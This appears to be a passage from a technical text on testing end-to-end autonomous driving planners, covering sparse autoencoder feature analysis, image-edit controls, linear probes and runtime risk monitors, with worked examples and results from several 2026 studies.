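Tesla's occupancy prediction network, which estimates the space that objects fill, influenced academic designs. *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* says that UniAD's designers referred to it and added semantic segmentation and a map drawn during driving. Predicting occupancy helps in a case like Herzberg's because the car can avoid an occupied space without first deciding whether it contains a pedestrian or a bicycle. But the car's planner may give the prediction little weight, and only an intervention on the planner would reveal this.

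Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1 produces a written chain of causes alongside the planned path. A later section discusses whether such explanations faithfully reflect how the model chose the path. An engineer can use Mobileye's RSS rules to check any planner's following distance, even if the planner itself is opaque.

The part of Waymo's model that proposes a path may bypass the model's readable outputs. Waymo's check on the vehicle's decisions during driving reduces this problem because it uses those outputs, but it still depends on them being right. In Tempe, 2.5 seconds before the impact, a checker that relied on Uber's prediction of a bicycle in the next lane would have approved the car's path.

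## Finding and testing the features inside a driving model

An end-to-end planner may rely on information that no display shows. Engineers can look for this information in the planner's activations using a sparse autoencoder, which is meant to separate the activations into features to label and test one at a time. Two teams applied the method to driving planners in 2026. Their results show that it can suggest useful hypotheses about a planner, but that confirming one takes much more work.

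### How a sparse autoencoder works

The autoencoder is a small network that engineers train on saved activations, leaving the driving model unchanged. In the form that both teams mainly used, it computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x,\;k)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations for one scene. The encoder $W_{\text{enc}}$ gives every feature in the dictionary a strength. TopK keeps the $k$ largest strengths and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU sets any negative strengths to zero. The decoder $W_{\text{dec}}$ multiplies each remaining strength by that feature's direction and adds the results to produce $\hat{x}$, a reconstruction of $x$. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise the squared error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$.

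A toy model has three activations, $x = (1.9, 2.3, 1.1)$, a dictionary of four features, and $k = 2$. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume the encoder finds each feature's strength by multiplying each activation by the matching number in the feature's direction and adding the results. For "vehicle ahead", this gives 0.6 × 1.9 + 0.8 × 2.3 = 2.98.

| Feature | Direction | Strength | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
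| Vehicle ahead | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 2.98 | Yes |
| Red light | (0, 0, 1) | 1.10 | Yes |
| Wet road | (0, 0.6, −0.8) | 0.50 | No |
| Left turn | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0.14 | No |

The reconstruction is 2.98 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 1.10 × (0, 0, 1) = (1.788, 2.384, 1.1), which keeps 99.8% of the squared size of the original. The error, (0.112, −0.084, 0), is exactly 0.14 times the left-turn direction, so the autoencoder has dropped a weak sign of a left turn. If the planner relies on that sign, the car will drive differently even though the reconstruction is nearly perfect.

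To switch off "vehicle ahead", an engineer changes 2.98 to zero and passes (0, 0, 1.1) to the rest of the planner. The features in the table have names to make the example easier to follow, but those in a real autoencoder have only numbers, and people have to work out what each one represents.

### The procedure, step by step

1. Choose a layer that everything relevant to the plan passes through.
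2. Train the autoencoder, put its reconstruction in place of the original activations, and measure how much the driving changes.
3. Label the features, starting from the scenes in which each is most active.
4. Estimate how strongly each feature affects the plan.
5. Raise a feature or set it to zero, and rerun the planner.
6. Retest on new scenes, and include behaviour that the change should have left alone.

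The choice of layer limits which features an autoencoder can find. Gagvani and colleagues used the 384 numbers from which their planner proposes and scores its paths. Franz Motzkus and Sebastian Bernhard, in *Driving the Wrong Way*, used the numbers just before their planners' scoring stage. Both choices are sensible because little can affect the chosen path without passing through these layers. Larger models may have no such point. Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *What Do They See?*, removed objects one at a time from images given to Nvidia's Alpamayo 1. The planned path changed substantially in about 17% of cases, but the removal left almost no trace in the token they had expected to carry information from the language model to the path generator. An engineer who trained an autoencoder only on that token would have missed these effects.

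For the fourth step there is a quick method and an exact one. Let $f$ be an output, such as the score for obeying traffic lights, and let $\bar{z}_i$ be the average strength of feature $i$. The quick estimate, attribution patching, multiplies the slope of the output by the feature's distance from its average. The exact test, activation patching, sets the feature to its average and reruns the planner:

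$$A_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial z_i}\,(z_i - \bar{z}_i), \qquad E_i = \big|\,f(z) - f(z \text{ with } z_i = \bar{z}_i)\,\big|$$

The quick estimate and the exact test can disagree badly, because the quick estimate relies on a slope and so has the same weakness as a saliency map. Suppose braking is $\min(1, 2v)$, where $v$ is the strength of "vehicle ahead", and $v$ is 1 in this scene and 0.1 on average. Braking is already at its maximum, so the quick estimate is zero, but the exact test replaces $v$ with its average and gives 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found the same problem in one of two robot-control models. The quick estimate tracked the exact test closely in GR00T N1.7 but not in π0.5, especially in its early layers.

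Motzkus and Bernhard combined the methods in what they call circuit analysis, which maps the features that influence each output. They ran the quick estimate on every feature and the exact test on the strongest candidates, then dropped the weaker links. This saves a lot of computing, but if the quick estimate wrongly puts a feature's influence near zero, that feature never gets an exact test.

### What Gagvani and colleagues found in a single-camera planner

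Gagvani and colleagues trained their planner on 250,000 samples from Waymo's public dataset for end-to-end driving, which concentrates on rare situations such as roadworks. Over five seconds, the planner's chosen path was on average 1.40 metres from the human driver's. The averages for three comparable planners were between 1.48 and 1.50 metres, so the model is competitive despite being small.

Dictionaries usually contain more features than there are activations. This one had 384 features for 384 activations, with 24 features active at a time. The researchers found four groups of features that tended to be active in the same scenes.

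| Label | Features in the group |
|---|---|
| Driving straight, slowly or stopped | 64 |
| Turning left slowly | 36 |
| Driving straight at high speed | 34 |
| Turning right slowly | 27 |

They then assigned each of 106,360 scenes to its most active group and used the group to guess whether the route instruction was left, right or straight on. The guess was right 98.3% of the time overall, with 99.8% for straight driving, 92.9% for left turns and 86.4% for right turns.

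The planner received the route instruction as an input, so finding it inside the model is less impressive than it sounds. The three separate figures can average 98.3% only if between 78% and 89% of the scenes involved driving straight, so always guessing "straight" would have scored at least 78%. The test is still a worthwhile check on the method, since an autoencoder that failed to recover a known input would be hard to trust with anything else. The grouping of features depends somewhat on the researchers' settings. When they accepted weaker correlations between features, 238 of them merged into a single group. The four groups remained under a stricter threshold, and a different clustering method put 94.3% of the features in the same groups.

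To measure how much the features depend on the camera image, the researchers ran each of 9,000 images with all three route instructions and two motion histories, one for a stationary car and one for a car cruising at about 6 m/s. The image alone explained 14.3% of the variation in the features. Its interaction with the other inputs explained another 18.5%, as when a red light matters more if the car is moving. The route instruction and motion history explained the remaining two-thirds independently of the image. The features therefore do more than copy the non-visual inputs, though the image's share could reflect differences in brightness as well as the presence of pedestrians.

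To find features that respond to particular things on the road, the team edited camera images. An object detector listed what was in a scene, a vision-language model proposed one change from a fixed list, and an image editor made the change. From 1,000 scenes they obtained 615 edited images, including 193 in which a green light became red, 145 with an added pedestrian and 46 with an added stop sign. They ran the planner on the original and edited images and recorded how much each feature rose or fell. In a separate test they raised each feature by hand and recorded the change in braking.

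If the planner uses a feature to stop for red lights, turning the light red should raise the feature, and raising the feature should make the car brake. Among the features that responded most to the edits, the direction was as expected 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation between the two effects was 0.172, so a feature's response to the edit explains only about 3% of the variation in its effect on braking (0.172² ≈ 0.03). Gagvani and colleagues call the alignment moderate and concede that some visually responsive features do not translate cleanly into braking. This is weak evidence that the features control braking, and an engineer who picked a feature because it responded to red lights would know very little about what the car would do if she changed it.

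Some individual features were much more dependable. Raising feature 137 increased braking in all 64 scenes tested, even though it belongs to the group labelled "driving straight at high speed", which doesn't suggest braking. The label describes the scenes in which the group is active, not how raising one of its features changes the car's plan. A feature's natural correlation with the car's behaviour was also a poor guide to the effect of raising it. The two agreed in direction for 56.7% of features on braking and 40.3% on the curvature of the path. The team only raised features, so the results can't show whether the car would fail to stop if a feature were missing, which is what a safety engineer would most like to know.

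Finally, the researchers used the features to improve the planner. They trained a small extra network to correct the scores of the planner's 50 candidate paths, and compared three versions.

| Input to the correcting network | Cut in path error | Average rank of the chosen path out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original planner) | – | 16.7 |
| Raw activations | 2.74% | 16.2 |
| New encoder of the same size, trained only for this task | 2.86% | 16.1 |
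| Sparse autoencoder's features | 3.44% | 15.6 |

The controls are the valuable part of this experiment. The features cut path error by 3.44%, or about 5 centimetres, but a network given the raw activations cuts it by nearly 4 centimetres. The features therefore made the planner's information slightly easier to use, reducing the error by about one more centimetre. This supports the claim that they contain real information about driving, but it has little to do with whether a person has understood them.

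### What Motzkus and Bernhard found in GTRS and iPad

Motzkus and Bernhard studied two stronger research planners, GTRS and iPad, which both score a set of candidate paths. GTRS has a separate output for each part of the score, such as progress, collisions and traffic lights, so the researchers could examine which features affect each output. They tested on NAVSIM, a public benchmark that uses recorded drives and scores a planned path from 0 to 1.

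Their first result concerns the autoencoder itself. Without one, GTRS scored 0.524. The table gives its score with different dictionaries inserted.

| Features | Active at once | Variance reproduced | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 16 | 96.5% | 0.485 |
| 128 | 32 | 98.1% | 0.418 |
| 256 | 64 | 99.5% | 0.497 |
| 1,024 | 64 | 99.0% | 0.510 |
| 1,024 | 128 | 99.2% | 0.552 |

The 128-feature version reproduces the activations better than the 64-feature version, but the model drives considerably worse with it. One of the more elaborate designs tested reproduced 90.5% of the variance but cut the driving score by more than half, to 0.238. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that the model still drives the same way with the autoencoder in place. The engineer should report the driving score with the autoencoder in place, and treat a large change as a defeater for anything she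 concludes from the features.

Motzkus and Bernhard appear to have settled on 256 features, although the model drove better with the largest dictionary. In the larger dictionaries, information about speed and route was spread over many features. The researchers also worried about memorised scenes, because NAVSIM contains several moments from the same drive and a large dictionary has room for features that respond to one particular street. If a feature's 50 most active scenes all show the car behind a bus, an engineer may label it "following a bus" without noticing that the scenes come from three drives. To test for this, Motzkus and Bernhard checked how well a small classifier could identify the drive from the features, and marked a dictionary down if the classifier succeeded too often. Two simpler checks would be to count the different drives among a feature's top scenes and to test its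 label on drives not used in training.

Labelling was also difficult because several features responded to a car ahead but differed in their sensitivity to its distance, type and colour. In one scene, a feature for yellow road markings at left turns was strongly active because a left turn was possible, but it counted against the straight path the planner chose. An engineer looking only at activity would have thought the feature favoured that path. The researchers also drew heatmaps of the pixels that contributed to each feature, but warn that these can mislead because a feature for weather has no particular location, and the design of GTRS's image network tends to make the centre of the picture light up whatever the feature.

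The clearest finding, which required no feature labels, was that removing the rear camera's images from iPad's input left the features unchanged and had no measurable effect on the output. A company could truthfully list a rear camera among such a planner's inputs even though the camera had no effect on its plans. This would be a serious defeater for a safety claim about changing lanes in front of faster traffic. Motzkus and Bernhard suspect that other models trained on NAVSIM behave the same way, presumably because using the rear view seldom improves planning on the recorded drives. The engineer can repeat the test without a sparse autoencoder by blanking the camera and comparing the plans.

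The best-known finding, from the circuit analysis, is that feature 58 in GTRS, which responds to a car close ahead, influences the score for obeying traffic lights. The proposed explanation is that a car close ahead often means a junction or a queue, so the planner learned in training to associate such cars with traffic lights. As one would hope, the car-ahead features had a much stronger influence on the collision scores for paths that would hit the car in front.

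If a planner partly uses the car in front to infer that it is obeying the light, it may do worse when it is first in the queue. The circuit shows that the feature changes the score in the ten scenes where each feature was most active, but not that the planner does worse at the front of the queue. GTRS scored 0.9987 out of 1 for traffic lights in the overall test, but that gives little reassurance because the score averages over ordinary scenes, and GTRS's traffic-light output is also at its maximum when there is no traffic light. To find out whether the problem occurs, an engineer would collect red lights with no car ahead and green lights with a stopped car ahead, and compare the chosen paths. A later section builds a small safety argument on this case.

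### Repairing a planner by switching features off

Motzkus and Bernhard then tried to improve GTRS by setting three features to zero in every scene. Feature 177 had a harmful influence on several parts of the score, and features 59 and 71 were closely correlated with it.

| Measure (higher is better) | Features on | Features off |
|---|---|---|
| Overall driving score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
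| Keeping to the right direction of travel | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| Keeping enough time to collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| Avoiding collisions it would cause | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.9987 | 0.9989 |
| Progress along the route | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The fair baseline for the overall score is the original planner without the autoencoder, which scored 0.524, so the gain is 0.069 rather than 0.096. This is still substantial for a change that required no retraining. However, progress fell by 16%, and the researchers describe the modified car as more conservative.

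The results do not show that the three features represented a fault, because anything that shortens the planned paths will tend to keep a car on the road and away from other vehicles. The paper doesn't report two controls that would help to show whether switching off the features corrected a fault or only shortened the paths: switching off three other features of similar strength, and shortening the original planner's paths by 16%. It also doesn't say whether the researchers chose the three features using the same scenes as for the final scores, which would inflate those scores.

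The paper doesn't identify what feature 177 represents, which is a deeper problem for a safety case. An engineer could report that the score rose, but she couldn't name the fault she had removed or say on which roads it would have mattered. The repair claim in the second section, that engineers have found and removed a known fault, requires both. She would also have to check for new harm, because a car that makes less progress may block a junction or merge too slowly. A planner that, like iPad, doesn't use its rear camera can hardly account for traffic behind it.

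### Checking that an image edit is a fair test

The labels and the causal claims often rest on edited images, and the editing software makes mistakes. In one of Gagvani and colleagues' failed examples, it added an oddly placed stop sign, warped the scene and deleted some parked cars. If a feature changes after such an edit, researchers can't tell whether the sign or the missing cars caused the change.

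Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, show how to control for this. They tested six released driving models by removing one pedestrian from each recorded image. A separate object detector found the pedestrian in every original image and in only 8.5% of the edited ones. They also pasted the image editor's patches onto empty road, which alone produced between 5% and 17% of the effect of removing a person. Their most useful control was to darken and tint each image to look like night, an edit that should not matter, and measure how far the plan moved. The detector still found the pedestrian in 89.9% of these images.

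The table gives their results on the nuScenes recordings. The collision columns show how often the planned path would have hit the pedestrian's real position when the researchers set the car's speed to 8 m/s.

| Model | Planned distance compared with a human's | Effect of removing the pedestrian, compared with darkening | Collisions, pedestrian visible | Collisions, pedestrian removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
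| DiffusionDrive | 0.50 | 0.23 | 7.6% | 9.2% |
| LTF | 0.79 | 0.23 | 9.9% | 10.7% |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 3.1% | 6.1% |
| AutoVLA | 1.01 | 0.44 | 32.1% | 29.8% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 1.13 | 0.25 | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| SimLingo | 2.19 | 0.23 | 40.5% | 36.6% |

Darkening the image moved every model's plan at least twice as far as removing the pedestrian did. Seeing the pedestrian hardly changed the collision rate. DiffusionDrive seldom hit anyone, mostly because it planned to travel half as far as a human would. A separate set of NAVSIM scenes contained 787 cases in which a model that couldn't see the pedestrian would have come within a metre of her. Seeing her produced a real avoiding movement in only 15 of those cases (1.9%).

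These figures are alarming, but the test was open-loop, and most of the 787 cases came from telling the models that a stationary car was moving at 4 or 8 m/s. The images then partly contradict the stated speed, which may make a model respond oddly. The comparison between edits is stronger evidence, and the same method applies directly to features. If feature 212 rises when an editor adds a pedestrian, an engineer should also darken the same image, because an equal rise would mean that "pedestrian" is the wrong label.

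She should also rerun the model on the unedited image, because many planners generate paths partly at random, and two runs on the same input can differ. Panda and colleagues ranked the objects in 210 scenes by how far Alpamayo 1's path moved when they removed each one, using three random seeds. Only 5.7% of objects kept the same rank in all three runs, and in one scene the most influential object was a tennis racket. The exact figures deserve little weight, since the preprint still has an unfilled placeholder in its results and the researchers gave the model a single still image with every other camera blanked. Even so, an edit has to move the path further than a change of seed does before she can attribute the movement to the edit.

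The number of edited images an engineer needs depends on the question. Yang and colleagues estimate that 14 are enough to show that lighting affects the plan more than a pedestrian does. Deciding whether a model responds properly to danger takes hundreds, all showing scenes that require it to react.

### Features that the dictionary does not contain

An autoencoder learns features that help it reconstruct common activations. A school bus's stop arm may appear in too few training scenes for the autoencoder to learn a separate feature for it, even if the planner responds to the arm. An engineer who finds no stop-arm feature in the dictionary therefore can't tell from its absence whether the car will stop.

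Common statistical practice widens the gap. Gagvani and colleagues left 125 of their 384 features out of the grouping because each was active in fewer than 0.5% of scenes, too few for reliable correlations. This was reasonable for their purpose, but 0.5% of their validation set is more than 500 scenes, and the situations that worry a safety engineer are often rarer than that. The engineer would do better to start with the hazard, collect or edit scenes that contain it, and see which features change, if any. If the plan changes and no feature does, the dictionary is missing something the planner uses. The next section describes linear probes, which partly avoid this problem because the engineer chooses in advance what to look for.

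### Replication and closed-loop tests

*Words in Motion* (2024) had already used sparse autoencoders to refine the directions that steer models forecasting how road users will move. For planners that drive the car, no one appears to have independently replicated either team's findings or tested such features in closed loop. The two teams' studies don't replicate each other, because they used different models and data and asked different questions.

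The nearest closed-loop evidence comes from robot arms. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) reports more than 420,000 trials, mostly in simulation, on six control models. In one experiment, an autoencoder placed inside the model π0.5 kept over 95% of the variance in its reconstruction, but task success fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. This happened because the activations had been averaged over the 50 steps of a planned movement, which erased the difference between approaching an object and grasping it. Processing each step separately preserved the robot's behaviour. A driving planner also produces a sequence of steps, and an open-loop score might not reveal that a reconstruction had blurred them, because the recorded human driver keeps the car on course.

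Their other main result shows that a plausible label for a model's activations can be wrong. They recorded the activations during one task and played them back while the model was shown a different scene. With π0.5, the arm repeated the movements of the recorded task 99.6% of the time. In tests on a real arm, they moved the block 10 to 15 centimetres from its recorded position. In all 50 trials the arm went to the old position and closed there, whether or not there was anything to grip. Activations that seemed to mean "pick up the block" meant something closer to "go to this spot". Grant and colleagues point out that steering a single feature could not have exposed the difference, because the block had always been at that spot in training.

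Cars ahead and red lights similarly tend to appear together. An engineer could separate them in a simulator by having GTRS approach a red light behind a car that then turns onto a side road, so that the planner has to stop, and stay stopped, with no car in front of it.

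## Using internal signals to warn of a failure before it happens

An engineer who wants warning of a particular hazard can train a linear probe to detect it, without waiting for an autoencoder to learn a feature for the hazard. She can also train a probe to detect signs that the car is about to crash. Either probe can serve as a runtime monitor that raises an alert during driving. Such probes predict some failures in simulation and on recorded drives but miss many, and a monitor that uses only the car's motion and planned path can do as well or better.

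### What a linear probe can find

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

$$\hat{y} = w \cdot h + b$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ the list of weights, $b$ a constant and $\hat{y}$ the estimate, such as the distance to the van ahead. The engineer saves activations from scenes where she knows the distance, then adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the estimates fit the known distances, without changing the driving model. She then tests the probe on new drives.

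An accurate probe, like an accurate depth map, doesn't prove that the planner uses the information. Suppose a model has two activations, 0.8 and 3.0. The planner uses only the first to set the braking force, at 80% of maximum. The second holds the distance to the van in tens of metres, because the model was also trained to estimate depth. A probe with weights 0 and 10 correctly gives 30 metres. If the engineer sets the second activation to zero, the probe's estimate falls to zero but the braking stays at 80%.

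A probe may also succeed because the answer was easy to work out from the model's inputs. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by training a second probe on the raw inputs and subtracting its score from the first probe's. Their probes predicted which cell of an eight-by-eight grid a nearby vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. The activations held more usable information than the inputs, but the difference was much smaller for vehicles that turned than for vehicles driving straight.

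They then tested whether the models used this information by shifting a vehicle's activations towards a different future position. The car's own plan changed in 36 of 59 scenes for a model trained to imitate human drivers, 37 of 58 for one trained by reinforcement learning, and 40 of 64 for one that forecasts traffic. A second probe decoded these plans from later activations, so the test measured changes in the models' representations rather than in driving.

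The analysis of collisions is more worrying for early warning. In the imitation model, the signal for the vehicle that the car was about to hit became clear only in the last second, and a probe can't detect a danger that the activations don't yet represent.

A probe used for warnings only has to predict the failure early enough for the warning to be useful, and to do so on roads outside its training data. Whether the planner uses the information that the probe reads matters less.

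### How the Structured Representation Probe works

Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, built a probe of this kind. Many end-to-end models keep separate lists of numbers for each road user, for the car itself and for each piece of the map. The Structured Representation Probe (SRP) learns one set of weights for each of these three sources, because a dangerous pedestrian and a dangerous junction may look quite different in the activations. It gives every element a score $\ell_n$, then pools all $N$ scores into one:

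$$g = \ln\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} e^{\ell_n}\right), \qquad r = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g}}$$

The final risk score $r$ lies between 0 and 1, and the monitor raises an alert when it reaches a threshold.

Suppose a scene has three harmless elements that each score −4 and a pedestrian stepping into the road who scores 2. A plain average would be −2.5, which gives a risk of 0.08. The formula gives $g = 0.62$ and a risk of 0.65, because the exponential lets one high score dominate. But if the same pedestrian appears among 99 harmless elements, the risk falls back to 0.08. Training may compensate by giving dangerous elements higher scores, but an engineer should test the monitor separately on crowded streets.

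To train the probe, the researchers ran each driving model in simulation and recorded its failures: colliding, running a red light or stop sign, and leaving the route. They labelled every frame in the two seconds before a failure as positive. This fixed window is practical, but the danger may have begun earlier or later. During training, the probe also had to predict the type of failure. Without this task, the share of one model's failures that the probe warned of fell from 50% to 42%.

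### Results in simulation

The researchers used the 220 routes of Bench2Drive, a benchmark in the CARLA driving simulator. They trained the probes on 132 routes, chose the best version and an alert threshold using another 44, and tested on the remaining 44. The three driving models (DriveTransformer, UniAD and VAD) stayed frozen.

SRP was compared with three other monitors. Temporal Consistency measures how much the car's plan and controls change from moment to moment. Task-Aware Risk samples other positions that nearby traffic might take and checks how they affect the plan. Task-Relevant Failure Detection compares the cost of the plan under different forecasts.

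The ROC-AUC in the table is the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen pre-failure frame a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so random guessing would score 0.5. The other columns use a threshold at which the monitor raises an alert on at most 5% of ordinary frames. Each cell gives the best alternative monitor's result first and SRP's second.

| Driving model | ROC-AUC | Failures with a warning | Average lead, counting misses as zero |
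|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 0.715 / 0.833 | 50.5% / 49.7% | 0.63 s / 0.70 s |
| UniAD | 0.751 / 0.868 | 57.3% / 72.5% | 0.77 s / 1.12 s |
| VAD | 0.810 / 0.853 | 73.9% / 71.3% | 1.16 s / 1.23 s |

SRP ranks frames better on every model, but it warns of clearly more failures only on UniAD. On DriveTransformer, about half the failures get no warning from either monitor. Each route contributes at most one failure to this column, so a test on 44 routes contains at most 44 failures, too few for a difference of one percentage point to be meaningful.

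Some successful warnings happen by chance. On DriveTransformer, Task-Relevant Failure Detection had a ROC-AUC of 0.496, no better than guessing, but its alerts preceded 32% of failures. On UniAD, its ROC-AUC was 0.520 and its alerts preceded 49% of failures. The two seconds before each failure contain 40 frames, and an alert in any one of them counts as a warning. An engineer should therefore compare the share of failures a monitor warns of with the share preceded by random alerts of the same frequency and duration, as well as with zero.

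The researchers set the 5% threshold in these results using the test routes themselves, which a company can't do for roads it hasn't yet driven. In a fairer test, they kept the thresholds from the earlier 44 routes and applied them to new ones. On 220 new Bench2Drive routes, the false-positive rate (the share of ordinary frames that raised an alert) was 2.7% to 6.4%, depending on the driving model, and 69% to 72% of failures got a warning. On 20 routes from another CARLA benchmark, the false-positive rate was 2.8% to 5.6%, and 50% to 68% of failures got a warning. The probes evidently generalise beyond their training routes, although all of these routes are in the same simulator.

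### Where the warnings come from

Liang and colleagues tested which source mattered by removing each one in turn from the finished DriveTransformer probe and resetting the threshold each time.

| Source deleted | Failures with a warning | Average lead, counting misses as zero |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.1% | 1.03 s |
| Other road users | 63.1% | 0.96 s |
| The car itself | 41.1% | 0.61 s |
| Map | 67.4% | 1.02 s |

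The warnings depend mostly on the activations that describe the car's own motion and plan. In a separate experiment, a new probe trained on these activations alone gave almost the same average lead time as the full probe. The monitor may therefore not need hidden activations, since the car's speed and planned path are available without them.

Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, tested this on VAD with the nuScenes recordings. They trained one monitor on VAD's planning activations, a second on the car's motion, route command and planned path, and a third on all of these inputs. The table gives the ROC-AUC for two kinds of failure.

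| Information the monitor receives | Path more than 2 m from the human's, on average | Path touches the road boundary when the human's does not |
|---|---|---|
| Planning activations | 0.868 | 0.780 |
| Motion, command and planned path | 0.924 | 0.818 |
| All of these | 0.917 | 0.802 |

The monitor without activations did better on both, and adding the activations produced no statistically clear gain. The first column is slightly biased towards the planned path, because that path helps to define the failure. The second column is a stricter test, because the monitor doesn't receive the map that determines whether the path touches the boundary.

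When failure meant a path error above 2 metres or a collision, the activations scored 0.844, compared with 0.815 for the planned path and command and 0.753 for the car's motion and command. Combining the car's motion, planned path and command gave 0.900, so testing the activations against only the two weaker sets of inputs would have reversed the conclusion. None of the three alternatives that Liang and colleagues tested is described as trained on recorded failures, so SRP's lead over them may come partly from its training rather than its access to activations. A monitor trained on the same failures, but given only the car's motion and plan, would show how much the activations add.

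Advani and colleagues studied two models with deliberately simple probes, so a better probe might still find something extra. They also show that an overall score can overstate how well a monitor works. For errors in the car's final heading, the route command alone scored 0.795, because such errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads. Within sharp turns, every monitor performed close to chance.

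### False alarms and time to brake

A monitor that scores 20 frames a second produces 72,000 scores an hour. Almost none of these frames precede a failure, so a 5% false-positive rate means about 3,600 false positives an hour. These may cluster into longer alarms. If each alarm lasted two seconds (40 frames), there would be 90 false alarms an hour, or one every 40 seconds. Passengers would be unlikely to accept a car that braked this often, and the braking would put the drivers behind it at risk.

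Bench2Drive's routes are full of hazards, whereas crashes on real roads are rare. A fleet that averages 25 mph and crashes once per million miles drives for 40,000 hours between crashes. At 90 false alarms an hour, it would have 3.6 million for every crash. The false-alarm rate on quiet roads may well be lower than 5%, but it would have to be several orders of magnitude lower before an alert could justify hard braking.

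SRP's average lead time of 0.70 seconds on DriveTransformer counts missed failures as zero. For the 49.7% of failures it did warn of, the average was 0.70 ÷ 0.497, or about 1.4 seconds.

Suppose the car is approaching a stationary obstacle at speed $v$ and would hit it in $T$ seconds. It is $vT$ metres away. If the brakes take $\delta$ seconds to respond and then slow the car at $a$, the car stops in time only if

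$$vT \ge v\delta + \frac{v^2}{2a}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad T \ge \delta + \frac{v}{2a}$$

With a delay of 0.3 seconds, the warning has to come at least this early:

| Speed | Firm braking (5 m/s²) | Hard braking (8 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 1.3 s | 0.9 s |
| 20 m/s | 2.3 s | 1.55 s |

An average warning of 1.4 seconds is just enough to stop a car travelling at 10 m/s. At 20 m/s, even hard braking would not stop the car in time, but it would cut the impact speed to about 7 m/s, which could save a life. Firm braking from 20 m/s needs 2.3 seconds of warning, longer than the two-second window the researchers used to train the probe. A safety claim for faster roads would need a monitor trained and tested on a longer window.

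The probe needs little computation. It has at most 2,300 adjustable parameters and takes between 1.9 and 6.5 milliseconds per frame on an Nvidia A100 processor, which is 0.2% to 2.7% of the driving model's own running time. This implies that DriveTransformer takes about 0.24 seconds per frame and UniAD nearly a second. Unlike a simulator, a car can't pause while the model computes. On that hardware, the probe could score only about four frames a second with DriveTransformer, and the delay before each alert would shorten the warning by about a quarter of a second.

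### Monitors based on uncertainty and unfamiliar inputs

A monitor can use signs of uncertainty in the driving model instead of learning from failures. In Monte Carlo dropout, engineers run the model several times with random parts switched off and measure how much the planned paths differ. In a deep ensemble, they train several copies and compare the results.

In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared both with RiskMonitor, a small network that learns which plans lead to collisions. One version uses only the activations for the plan and the other road users. A second version also uses the distances between the planned path and the paths the model forecasts for those road users. They counted a plan as a collision if it came within a metre of a road user's recorded position, as 8% of UniAD's plans on nuScenes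 did. The table gives precision at the thresholds that caught 50% and 70% of the collisions.

| Monitor on UniAD | ROC-AUC | Precision, catching 50% | Precision, catching 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.640 | 13% | 11% |
| Rule: does the plan overlap a forecast path? | 0.786 | 58% | 19% |
| Deep ensemble | 0.815 | 59% | 36% |
| RiskMonitor, activations only | 0.824 | 34% | 24% |
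| RiskMonitor, activations and distances | 0.903 | 63% | 37% |

Dropout was barely useful. One likely reason is that a model's uncertainty can be high when it is choosing between two safe paths, or low when it has chosen a dangerous one. The ensemble did much better on UniAD, but only because its five copies each voted on whether the plan overlapped a forecast path. On VAD the same method scored 0.700, below the simple rule.

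The activations-only version of RiskMonitor had a higher ROC-AUC than the simple rule but raised many more false alarms when catching half the collisions. Engineers should therefore compare monitors at the threshold they intend to use. Adding the forecast paths, which are readable intermediate outputs, improved RiskMonitor on all four planners tested. An engineer can also check why a rule that uses these paths raised an alert. However, the distances, like reachable sets, leave out undetected road users.

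Monitors for unfamiliar inputs measure how far a scene's activations lie from those in the training data. On VAD, Advani and colleagues found that these scores performed close to chance, with a ROC-AUC of 0.500 for camera features and 0.526 for bird's-eye-view features. The scores worked better on LaneSegNet, a model that draws lane maps. There, the bird's-eye-view score predicted large map errors with a ROC-AUC of 0.729, but a monitor that used only the finished map reached 0.825.

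The weak result for planning makes sense because an unfamiliar scene, such as an empty road under fresh snow, may be easy to drive, while a familiar junction is dangerous when a child runs out. An unfamiliar-input score is better suited to checking whether the car has left its operational design domain, but that is a different claim and needs its own test.

For all three driving models, plan stability had the highest ROC-AUC of the alternatives Liang and colleagues tested. It needs no access to activations, so a company can keep using it after changing the driving model, whereas a probe's weights apply only to the model they were trained on. However, a car can follow a stable plan into a van it hasn't detected. Other monitors compare a model's written reasons with its path, and they depend on those reasons being faithful.

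### What the car does after an alert

An alert does not prevent a failure by itself. The car can respond by slowing down, stopping, or handing control to a person or to simpler software, and each response needs a different amount of warning.

Slowing down is the best response to a doubtful alert, because a false alarm then does little harm. Schneider and colleagues suggest adjusting safety margins, such as the following distance, to the current risk. They warn that a perception network's uncertainty is often high enough to trigger a response too frequently, and recommend combining uncertainty estimates from several moments.

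Stopping suits a more certain alert, but a stationary car in a motorway lane is also a hazard. Handing over to a person is hardest, because at automation level 3 the driver may look away from the road and needs time to understand the scene again. Schneider and colleagues note that engineers often doubt whether current perception systems can see far enough ahead to give the driver that time, and a warning of 1.4 seconds is too short.

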